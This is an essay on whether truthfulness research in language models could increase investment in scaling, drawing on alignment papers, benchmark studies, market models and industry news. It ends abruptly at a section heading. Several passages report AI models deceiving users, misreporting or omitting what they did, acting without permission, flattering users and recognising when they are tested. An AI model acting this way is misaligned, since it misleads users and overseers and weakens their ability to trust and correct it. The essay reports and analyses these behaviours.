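# Research on truthful language models and investment in scaling: the risk, the evidence, and what labs can do about it

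## The question and where it comes from

Truthful language models are AI systems that write text and rarely state falsehoods they could have avoided. Building them is a goal of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. It is also good business, since customers have reason to prefer a system whose answers they can rely on. In 2021 and 2022, researchers concerned about the dangers of advanced AI asked whether this commercial appeal might undo the safety benefit. If truthful models sell better, research on truthfulness could draw more money into building larger and more powerful models, which could then arrive before anyone knows how to make them safe.

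### Language models and how developers train them

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called weights or parameters. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. To write an answer, it picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

Developers build such a model in two main stages. In pretraining, they run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve its predictions. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which encodes a great deal of information about the world but makes a poor assistant. Web pages often list one question after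 another, so a base model may well continue a question with more questions. It may also repeat a popular myth, because the myth is what usually comes next.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished base model on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of data. It takes much less computing power than pretraining and much more human labour. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how a team at OpenAI applied it to GPT-3, the company's 175-billion-parameter base model, in three steps:

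1. Contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt from best to worst. On these rankings, which covered about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer.
3. The language model then produced responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm shifted the language model's weights towards responses with higher scores.

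The reward model substitutes for the contractors, who could not read every output. Developers can repeat the last two steps, collecting new rankings of the improved model's outputs. The procedure optimises for what a particular group of raters prefers, and those preferences favour true answers only to the extent that the raters can recognise which answers are true.

Fine-tuning can change a model's usefulness without changing its size. In one study, contractors preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

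### Scaling

Scaling means improving models by training and running them with more computing power, data and parameters, and investment in scaling is the money companies spend on this. Much of its appeal goes back to work at OpenAI by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* found that the loss *L*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, falls as a power law in model size, the amount of data and the computing power used for training. For computing power *C*, *L* ∝ *C*^(−α), where α is a positive constant, so each tenfold increase in *C* cuts the loss by the same proportion. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, and design details such as the network's width or depth made little difference within a wide range. A company could therefore forecast roughly how much better at prediction a larger model would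 be before paying for it.

The sums invested have since grown. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and reported that AI companies had announced more than $100 billion of investment in data centres. They also reported that most improvement came from larger pretraining runs until about 2025, and that more of it has since come from post-training, which includes fine-tuning, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Scaling therefore includes running models as well as training them.

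### Cotra's proposal

Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy raised the question of investment in March 2021 as an objection to her own proposal. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021), she urged alignment researchers to take existing large models and get the most useful work out of them on practical tasks, such as giving health advice. GPT-3 had processed an enormous amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so it plausibly had the material for better advice than strangers on Reddit would give, but it tended to continue a prompt as a random internet user might. Researchers would need to work out how to extract the better advice, and how people who know less medicine than the model contains could tell whether they had succeeded.

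Cotra regarded this as a small version of a problem that will matter more later, when people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves at nearly everything. She called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it had the potential to outdo some reference group of people at one task. She wanted "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice or summarising research, where no simple formula can score the result. One design, which she called sandwiching, puts the model between two groups of people. For example, expert programmers first train a model to write code. People who cannot program then try to train one that does as well, using AI-written explanations or splitting the problem among many helpers. Comparing their model with the experts' shows how close they have come.

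Two of her rules for what belongs in this programme bear on investment. The first excludes making a model larger, so training GPT-4 would not have counted. The second nearly requires making the model useful enough that it could become a product after some design and engineering work. A researcher who follows both rules doesn't directly add to scale, but does demonstrate what existing scale can do.

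The objection in Cotra's post is that those demonstrations might reveal abilities people had not appreciated and so inspire others to invest more in scaling, or in making AI useful in less principled ways, which could do more harm than the research does good. She called the question very contentious and said it bothered her less than it bothered many others in the field. She replied that an investment boom was already under way and that, by her estimate, each dollar of alignment work would have to bring in about a hundred dollars of other spending to matter in proportion. She added that the researchers would partly displace people doing similar work for profit, and that their results might shift some money from larger models to fine-tuning. She was also not fully convinced that speeding up AI would be bad on balance. Still, she thought exciting demonstrations were far more likely than written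 arguments to attract investors, and the objection made her somewhat less enthusiastic, largely because she deferred to colleagues who felt it more strongly.

Readers discussed both the proposal and the objection in the comments on Cotra's post. One wrote that the plan resembled what OpenAI was already doing. Another shared an argument, credited to Justin Shovelain, that alignment researchers' work may be closer to the path towards highly general AI than ordinary commercial or academic work is. If so, comparing budgets understates the influence of alignment researchers' work.

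### Hilton's proposal

Cotra wrote in a footnote that the most plausible rival to her own slogan was to get language models to answer questions honestly. She feared that this would narrow the field and draw people to work on lies that humans can easily catch. Others found the narrower aim appealing. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) observed in *Truthful AI* that social norms and laws against fraud, perjury and defamation hold human speakers to the truth, and argued that society could set more precise standards for machines. In *Truthful and honest AI*, Evans called for research on systems that are highly competent and do not lie to people.

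In January 2022, Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher who contributed to that call, turned the aim into an engineering target in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (Hilton, 2022). He proposed building language models that are useful for a wide range of language tasks, competitive with the best systems of their day at those tasks, and truthful, meaning that they rarely state negligent falsehoods in deployment. WebGPT, an OpenAI model that searched the web and cited what it found, was an early attempt to build one.

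A negligent falsehood is a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have known this. Confidently misnaming the capital of France would count, but repeating a figure that every reputable source printed and only later corrected would not. Hilton chose this narrower category because it isolates failures of alignment, in which the system could have avoided the error but made it anyway. Falsehoods in general often come from ignorance, and reducing ignorance is ordinary capabilities research, which aims to make models able to do more. He acknowledged that the line between alignment and capabilities is blurry, and accepted some work on capabilities that improve truthfulness as long as it did not become the main focus.

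AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Hilton used "warm-up" to mean a practical goal, achievable within a few years, with the same structure as the problem of aligning such a system. The definition includes competitiveness because safe AGI that performs much worse than its unsafe rivals may go unused, and Hilton wanted researchers to practise under the same constraint. This condition also has an economic consequence, because customers might choose a system that meets it.

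For the next few years he had in mind an assistant that works purely through text messages and attempts any reasonable task with no side effects in the outside world. He gave two targets for its truthfulness:

- In ordinary use, 99.9% of the claims that it does not hedge are free of negligent falsehood.
- Of AI researchers with no special knowledge of the system, 90% cannot get it to state a negligent falsehood in a conversation of 10 back-and-forth messages.

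At the first threshold, a user who reads 20 unhedged claims a day would meet a negligent falsehood about once in 50 days. The second target concerns people who are trying to make the system fail. It is separate because a model can be reliable on everyday questions and still fail under deliberate pressure. An assistant could meet both targets by hedging everything, so Hilton added that it should not express doubt about claims that most people would find it unreasonable to qualify. He called the numbers indicative and thought that reaching them would take a lot of work but no fundamental insights, given "pre-trained models of the future" and a combination of WebGPT's methods with other training techniques. The plan therefore depended on better base models being developed, regardless of who funded them.

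Hilton acknowledged that the proposal resembled capabilities research more than most alignment work does, because it aimed at a working system, and that this strengthened two familiar objections. The first was replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the same work anyway. He expected few people outside the alignment community to work on negligent falsehoods in the near future. The second was investment in scaling, which he discussed in two sentences. He granted that the economic value of truthfulness makes the research more likely to cause harm this way. He held that Cotra's reply still stood and that the concern was not a major one, but added that researchers should be "especially cautious and responsible around publication and deployment decisions", without specifying what such caution would involve.

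### The argument in five premises

Neither Cotra nor Hilton numbered the steps, but the objection that both had in view comes apart into five:

1. Research on truthfulness makes language models more valuable.
2. More valuable models attract more spending on scaling.
3. That spending would not otherwise have come, or not so soon.
4. Faster scaling does harm.
5. The harm exceeds what the research contributes to safety.

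The conclusion that the research does more harm than good through its effect on investment depends on all five premises, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true. Investors might respond to better models by paying for fine-tuning and customer support rather than scaling, which would make premise 2 false. They might also have already committed the same money, which would make premise 3 false. Someone who accepts the first four premises can still favour the research if its contribution to safety is large enough. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33% chance.

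The same argument can be written as one inequality. Let *I* be the investment effect, the extra spending on scaling that would not have occurred, or not so soon, without the research. Let *h* be the average harm from each extra dollar, and *B* the benefit to safety, measured in the same units as the harm. The research does net harm when *I* × *h* > *B*. Premises 1 to 3 together mean that *I* is greater than zero, premise 4 means that *h* is greater than zero, and premise 5 compares *I* × *h* with *B*.

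Hilton accepted premise 1 outright. The reply he adopted from Cotra addresses the later premises. Her point about redirecting money towards fine-tuning concerns premise 2, her points about the existing boom and displaced profit-seekers concern premise 3, and her doubts about whether acceleration is bad concern premise 4. The hundred-to-one estimate concerns the size of *I*. For premise 3, replaceability applies to the research's benefits as well as to the spending. If nobody else would soon have done the research, the researchers are responsible for both its benefits and any spending it sets off.

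Caution in publication and deployment mainly affects premises 2 and 3. A laboratory that has found a way to make models more truthful can decide how much of the method to publish, when to publish it, and whether to release the improved model to the public. These decisions affect premise 2 by changing how many competitors can build the improvement into their products and how much of it investors see. Waiting until comparable systems are on sale weakens premise 3, because most of the spending that the laboratory's own release would have prompted is then already on the way. None of these decisions changes how useful the method is or how much harm a given amount of extra scaling does. However, waiting reduces *B*, because other safety researchers cannot build on a result they have not seen.

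## Truthfulness, accuracy and honesty: which of them makes a model more capable

Premise 1 of the argument is that research on truthfulness makes language models more valuable. The research may do this by enabling a model to do more, or by making what the model already does easier to rely on. Alignment researchers have worried mostly about the first effect, and many try to avoid projects that raise general capabilities. A researcher who avoids only those projects can still make a model worth more money by making it easier to rely on. How much research can have one effect without the other depends on which property it improves, because people use "truthfulness" for several.

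### Four properties

Accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its results, so a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. An honest model asserts only what it internally represents as true. The fourth property, on which Hilton based his targets, is avoiding negligent falsehoods.

A model can have some of these properties without the others. A model that gets half of all chemistry questions right, and gives each answer with 50% confidence, is well calibrated but not very accurate. One that repeats a wrong date it learned from its training text is honest but inaccurate.

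Evans and colleagues wrote the difference between truthfulness and honesty as logical conditions that hold for every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. An honest system can still state falsehoods if some of its beliefs are false. A system that never speaks is trivially truthful and honest, so Evans and colleagues also wanted developers to make systems more likely to state a truth when someone asks for it.

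Evans and colleagues proposed holding AI systems to truthfulness rather than honesty. A judge can compare a statement with the world, but to test honesty, the judge has to know what the system believes, and it is unclear whether a system like GPT-3 has beliefs at all. Enforcing honesty alone can also lead to what they called strategic delusion, in which training pushes a system to believe falsehoods because stating them earns a reward. They counted calibration as part of a broader kind of truthfulness, which they thought desirable but too vague to enforce.

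Whether a falsehood is negligent depends on the information the system had, how well AI at the time understood the subject, and the standards of proof people apply to it. An error that no system could have caught in 2021 becomes negligent once ordinary systems can catch it, so a developer has to keep up with general progress in AI to keep its rate of negligent falsehoods from rising.

### The case for leaving accuracy alone

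In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warned that safety research can make AI more dangerous by making it more capable. Their examples of general capabilities included accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning, and making sequences of decisions. A more capable system may make fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. They used the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety research.

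A diagram by Hendrycks and Mazeika plots three models by general capabilities and by a safety metric. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on the safety metric and the same on general capabilities, while model C scores higher on both. Hendrycks and Mazeika considered B the clearer improvement. C is safer by the metric, but its extra capability could help or harm, and its balance between safety and capability may be no better than A's. They advised researchers to measure both quantities before and after applying a method, and to prefer methods that produce models like B.

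They divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. They said that raising accuracy "clearly advances general capabilities", and recommended working on calibration and honesty instead. They also worried that training a model on human preferences for ordinary tasks tends to make it more capable in general, because people prefer smarter models.

They also considered the objection that safety work could give companies a false sense of security and lead them to deploy models earlier. They replied that many companies had no credible safety effort that could falsely reassure them, but that the field should watch for the problem in future. This objection concerns what companies do with a safer model, which neither axis of the diagram measures.

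### TruthfulQA and model size

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) found that larger models of the time tended to be less truthful, which gave researchers a reason to treat truthfulness as a separate goal from scaling. The paper tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, on subjects from health and law to conspiracy theories. The questions were designed to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because people often write them.

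To build the test, Lin and colleagues drafted questions, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. They also scored whether each answer was informative.

The truthful share of GPT-3's answers fell from 37% at 350 million parameters to 20% at 175 billion. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that mirrors reflect light, and the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. However, the informative share rose from 73% to 98%. Much of the small models' lead in truthfulness came from uninformative answers, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 14% to 18%. A human participant's answers were true 94% of the time and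 both true and informative 87% of the time.

Lin and colleagues checked whether odd phrasing caused the errors. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. The misconceptions therefore seem to account for most of the drop. They concluded that fine-tuning was a more promising route to truthfulness than scaling alone. Results they later added in an appendix fit this conclusion. In several newer systems, whose developers had fine-tuned them or filtered the training data more heavily, truthfulness rose again at the largest sizes, though slowly.

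### What the Safetywashing study measured

By 2024, more capable models generally scored higher on TruthfulQA. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined which common safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, measure anything apart from general capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote the paper, so they were testing their own earlier advice.

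The method has three steps:

1. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They did the same separately for 27 base models.
2. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. A model's capabilities score is its position on that line. This single number captured about 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models.
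3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed (Spearman's correlation). A result of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. They repeated this with the computing power used in training, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues noted that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and they treated anything below 40% as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models, with every measure scored so that higher means safer.

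| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% | 77.2% |
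| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

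On this evidence, TruthfulQA scores correlate with general capability about as closely as scores on one college entrance exam correlate with scores on another. However, the more capable chat models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Scaling did not fix this sycophancy, which is closer to a failure of honesty than to a lack of knowledge.

Whether calibration correlated with capability depended on how calibration was measured. Ren and colleagues compared each measure with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, instead of the capabilities score. The correlation was 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error, which compares stated confidence with actual success, and 95.5% for the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The Brier score is the sum of a squared calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a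 model becomes more accurate. If one model is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, both have zero calibration error, but the second term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the other. A laboratory could therefore report a better Brier score as progress on calibration when its new model is only more accurate.

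These figures support the advice to work on calibration and honesty, but they compare finished models and do not show how a training method would change a single model, where the same pattern may not hold. When Lin and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 model a prompt that encouraged careful answers, its share of truthful answers rose from 20% to 58% with no change to its weights. A method intended to improve calibration might also raise accuracy, however weakly the two correlate across models.

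Ren and colleagues accepted that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single fixed model. They doubted that a rule to hold the model fixed would last, because researchers tend to drop such rules once a benchmark becomes popular, so they preferred benchmarks that control for capability by design. But to find out whether a given project has a capabilities externality, researchers still need the before-and-after comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika asked for.

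The correlations can also change over time. In 2021, larger models scored lower on TruthfulQA, but among the base models of 2024, scores rose with capability, with a correlation of 69.7%. Better-filtered training data may partly explain the change, and by 2024 the questions had been public long enough to appear in that data.

### Why models guess

Much current work on truthfulness aims to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model makes confidently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to both pretraining and post-training.

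The first cause of hallucination lies in pretraining. Some facts follow no pattern. For example, a model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about as high as the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% wrong. The proof assumes a weak form of calibration, which standard pretraining tends to produce. A developer could build a language model that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise says "I don't know", so hallucination is not inevitable for language models in general.

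Fine-tuning could teach a model to admit ignorance more often, but the tests developers use to compare models discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They proposed that tests state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is then *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is nine points per error.

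OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post published with the paper, compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model had slightly higher accuracy, but only about a quarter of the answers it gave were correct, compared with nearly half for the newer model. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining, but it does show that models with similar accuracy can have very different error rates.

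The post adds that calibration can take much less computation than accuracy. For example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline to answer a question in Māori, whereas a model that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

Some evaluators now score errors separately. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched a test of about 6,000 questions with three results: accuracy, an index that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, and a hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. According to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper on the test, the questions measure recall without search tools and focus on professional and academic subjects.

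Leading models have become more accurate, but declining questions they can't answer correctly is still a separate skill. The most accurate model has not always come first on the index. On a leaderboard from earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%, but it scored only 20 on the index, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 26. These figures imply that GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. By the autumn, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 44, just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, at 67%, but its two scores imply that it answered about 24% of the questions wrongly, which is nearly three quarters of those it failed to get right. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, so it must have declined nearly every question it could not answer.

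### An example with 100 questions

An invented example shows why this skill matters commercially. Three models are asked the same 100 questions. A right answer saves the customer $1 of work, a wrong one costs $3 to fix, and "I don't know" costs nothing.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 68 | 85 |
| Wrong | 30 | 7 | 15 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 70% | 91% | 85% |
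| Value to the customer | −$20 | $47 | $40 |

Suppose a developer trains model A to decline questions when it is unsure, without changing its other answers, and the result is model B. Of the 25 questions B declines, A got 2 right and 23 wrong. B is better than A at separating its good answers from its bad ones, but it has no additional knowledge. C is a more capable model that has learned the answers to 15 more questions than A, and it still guesses when unsure.

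The three correspond roughly to the models in Hendrycks and Mazeika's diagram. B comes last on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. A researcher checking for a capabilities externality would find that accuracy had dropped by two points and conclude that the method was harmless in this respect. But to a customer, A is not worth using even if it is free, B is worth up to $47 per hundred questions, and C is worth less than B. With these numbers, B beats C whenever a wrong answer costs more than about $2.13. An error in law or medicine might cost far more, but someone looking for party ideas would do better with C.

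So research can have an investment effect without having a capabilities externality. The developer of B can sell something that nobody would have bought before, and investors may respond to that revenue as they would to revenue from a smarter model. A before-and-after test of capabilities cannot detect this effect. The training method behind B would pass such a test, even though it adds $67 to what the customer gets from model A, more than the $60 difference between C and A.

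The example also depends on treating each question separately. Suppose an AI system has to complete ten steps, each as hard as one of these questions, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Model A would finish about 3% of such tasks (0.7 to the tenth power) and C about 20%. If B can pass the steps it is unsure of to a person who always gets them right, 93% of steps succeed and B finishes about 48% of tasks. Better calibration then lets B and its helper do work that A could hardly do. Working on calibration is therefore a less reliable way to avoid raising capabilities in systems that act over many steps than in systems that answer questions.

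### Four harder cases

Retrieval, in which a system such as WebGPT looks up documents before answering, raises accuracy without adding facts to the model's weights. Tests would show a large gain in capability if they allowed searching and none if they forbade it. Customers buy the system with its search tool, so the tests that allow searching are the relevant ones, and retrieval belongs with accuracy. It also makes more falsehoods negligent, since the system could have checked them. Honesty need not change, because a system can faithfully report a mistaken source.

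Abstention improves calibration only when it is selective, and it can conflict with honesty. If a model internally represents the right answer but replies "I don't know", the reply is a false statement about the model, though Lin and colleagues' scoring counts it as truthful.

A model may also repeat a misconception even though it would give the right answer under a different prompt. This is a failure of honesty, and correcting it adds no knowledge to the model, but users get more right answers and accuracy on ordinary benchmarks rises. Whether the correction has a capabilities externality then depends on whether capability means what the weights contain or what a user can get out of them. Only the second matters to a customer, and Cotra's proposal was about closing the gap between the two.

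Lin and colleagues pointed out that when a model gives a false answer, it is hard to establish that it had the knowledge to answer correctly. The careful prompt made GPT-3 much more truthful, but the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18% to 21%, while the informative share fell from 98% to 63%. The prompt mostly led GPT-3 to give noncommittal answers more often, and brought out little hidden knowledge.

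Detecting lies from a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, comes closest to pure work on honesty. Evans and colleagues suggested something like a lie-detector test for AI, and Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that activations carry signals about whether an answer is correct and how uncertain the model is. A developer could train a small classifier on these signals to flag suspect statements. To detect dishonesty, the classifier must pick out statements that conflict with what the model represents as true, because one that only predicts errors is a tool for calibration.

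The classifier's effect on capability depends on how the developer uses it. If it only alerts human overseers, the model itself doesn't change. If the developer uses it to choose the best of several draft answers, accuracy can rise, and the project then has a capabilities externality. If the developer trains the model to avoid triggering it, the model may learn to represent falsehoods as true, which is the strategic delusion that Evans and colleagues described. Even a classifier that only alerts overseers has commercial value, since a hospital might pay for a medical assistant with one and refuse the same assistant without it.

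## How more truthful models could raise spending on scaling

When a hospital buys a medical assistant it would otherwise have refused, the developer gains revenue. But premise 2 of the argument, that more valuable models attract more spending on scaling, holds only if the developer or its investors then put money into computing power, data and larger models. This could happen in at least five ways: customers may buy more, investors may notice abilities they had missed, a developer may release a model it would have held back, rivals may spend to catch up, and people who had urged caution may relax. Even if one of these happens, a developer will buy more computing power only if truthfulness raises the return on that computing power, and in some markets truthfulness lowers it.

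### Adoption

When a model makes fewer errors, its developer can charge customers for part of what they save. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, derived this result for a market with one language model provider and several competing firms that build the model into their services. In the paper's example, the firms are travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, but Tsoy assumes that the provider's does not.

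The game has four stages:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, measured by the number of training examples, *n*.
2. The provider bargains with each firm over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add with its own data, *k*.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and consumer demand sets the prices.

Safety here means any behaviour that more data and training can improve, including not giving unqualified advice, so it overlaps with truthfulness. A firm's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*N*^β, where *a* includes the costs that remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures the costs that training can remove, and β measures how quickly training removes them. *N* is the effective amount of safety training, *k* + *n*^ρ, where *k* is the firm's own data and *n* is the provider's general data. The exponent ρ is between 0 and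 1 because general data helps a firm less than its own data does.

The provider has a reason to prevent accidents even though they do not hurt it directly, because bargaining gives it a share of what each firm gains from using the model, and that gain is larger when accidents are rarer. Firms also use the model more when there are fewer accidents. When the firms pay a subscription that covers running costs plus a fixed sum, each firm's output is proportional to 1 minus its unit cost, where 1 is the highest price any consumer would pay. If better training cuts every firm's unit cost from 0.50 to 0.45, the firms produce 10% more and run the model about 10% more. Nobody in the game chooses how large a model to train, but scaling includes running models, so fewer errors lead to more computing even without that choice.

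Because the provider keeps only part of the value it creates, it tends to invest too little in safety. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, ρ is 0.5, the fee is a subscription and the firms still do some of their own training. By Tsoy's formulas, the provider then collects a quarter of the training examples that would maximise the industry's total profit. Competition between providers would shrink its revenue further. If firms could switch freely, providers would cut their fees until none earned anything from the service. Customers can therefore gain a great deal from truthfulness without giving developers much more to spend on larger models.

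These results follow from the paper's assumptions, not from sales data. Cotra made a related claim about actual markets in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*: a company can avoid tasks where human feedback is hard to get, but its product must still be fairly reliable to be commercially viable. Yet customers already buy models that guess when they lack the information to answer. OpenAI was raising money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Managers who say they aren't buying because of inaccuracy may also find another reason, such as cost or data security, once accuracy improves. Errors probably deter customers from particular uses, such as legal and medical work, more than from buying models at all.

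### Demonstration

An overhang is a gap between what systems could do and what people have noticed or exploited. The objection in Cotra's post was that demonstrations would close part of this gap and attract investment. Investors impressed by an existing model may infer that a larger one could do more. Cotra also noted that making a model larger is often a cost-effective way for a company to improve its results, so an investor impressed by careful fine-tuning might sensibly pay for more chips. ChatGPT is the usual example of a product that had this kind of effect.

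Truthfulness itself is hard to demonstrate. Suppose one assistant meets Hilton's target, with 99.9% of its claims free of negligent falsehood, and another reaches 99%. Someone who checks 100 claims from each has a 90% chance of finding no negligent falsehoods from the first and a 37% chance of finding none from the second. Telling them apart reliably takes a long trial, and in a short one, a model that admits ignorance can look worse than one that bluffs.

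When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it promoted the model's ability to build financial models and do scientific work, and its win over Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a benchmark. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI also claimed the documents the model produced followed users' directions more closely. That claim is closer to one about reliability, but it was one of several selling points. Investors are more likely to react to a system that does impressive work and is also truthful, as Hilton's would be, than to truthfulness alone.

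### Release

A developer earns nothing from a model that it considers too deceptive to sell. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also did tasks it had no permission to do, without checking with the user. Misreporting its own actions is a clear case of negligent falsehood, because a system normally has a record of what it has just done.

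GPT-6.1 Astra was also more capable. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes it as better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, a fault OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI had paid for the extra capability but could not sell the model in that form. A training method that made the model's reports honest would have removed one of the barriers to selling it.

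However, OpenAI lost less from the decision than it might seem, partly because the pretraining was not wasted. The company planned to keep the shelved model's base for later GPT-6 models and to use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The day after news of the decision broke, OpenAI also launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's prices.

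GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months after the cancellation, and it was not clearly more honest than the version already on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". In a summary quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results on such tests less reassuring. Dishonesty can delay a release, but in this case OpenAI kept selling other models and launched the next one despite some dishonesty.

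### Rivalry

If one developer wins customers with a more truthful model, its rivals may spend more to win them back. Tsoy's analysis shows why this spending can exceed what the industry as a whole would choose. When one of the firms that use the model cuts its costs, it gains partly by taking sales from the others. Its gain is (2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ) times the industry's, where *m* is the number of firms and γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. At γ = 0.5, the ratio is 1.33 for two firms and 4 for ten. Competition therefore leads firms to do more safety training than would maximise their joint profit.

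AI developers may face the same incentive when they buy computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing hard for business customers in late 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's stock market debut. This is evidence that the companies are rivals, but not that truthfulness drives their competition. A developer that loses customers because its model makes things up could improve its fine-tuning instead of pretraining a larger model. It would also have less revenue to spend, so the leader's extra investment might partly replace its rival's.

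### Reassurance

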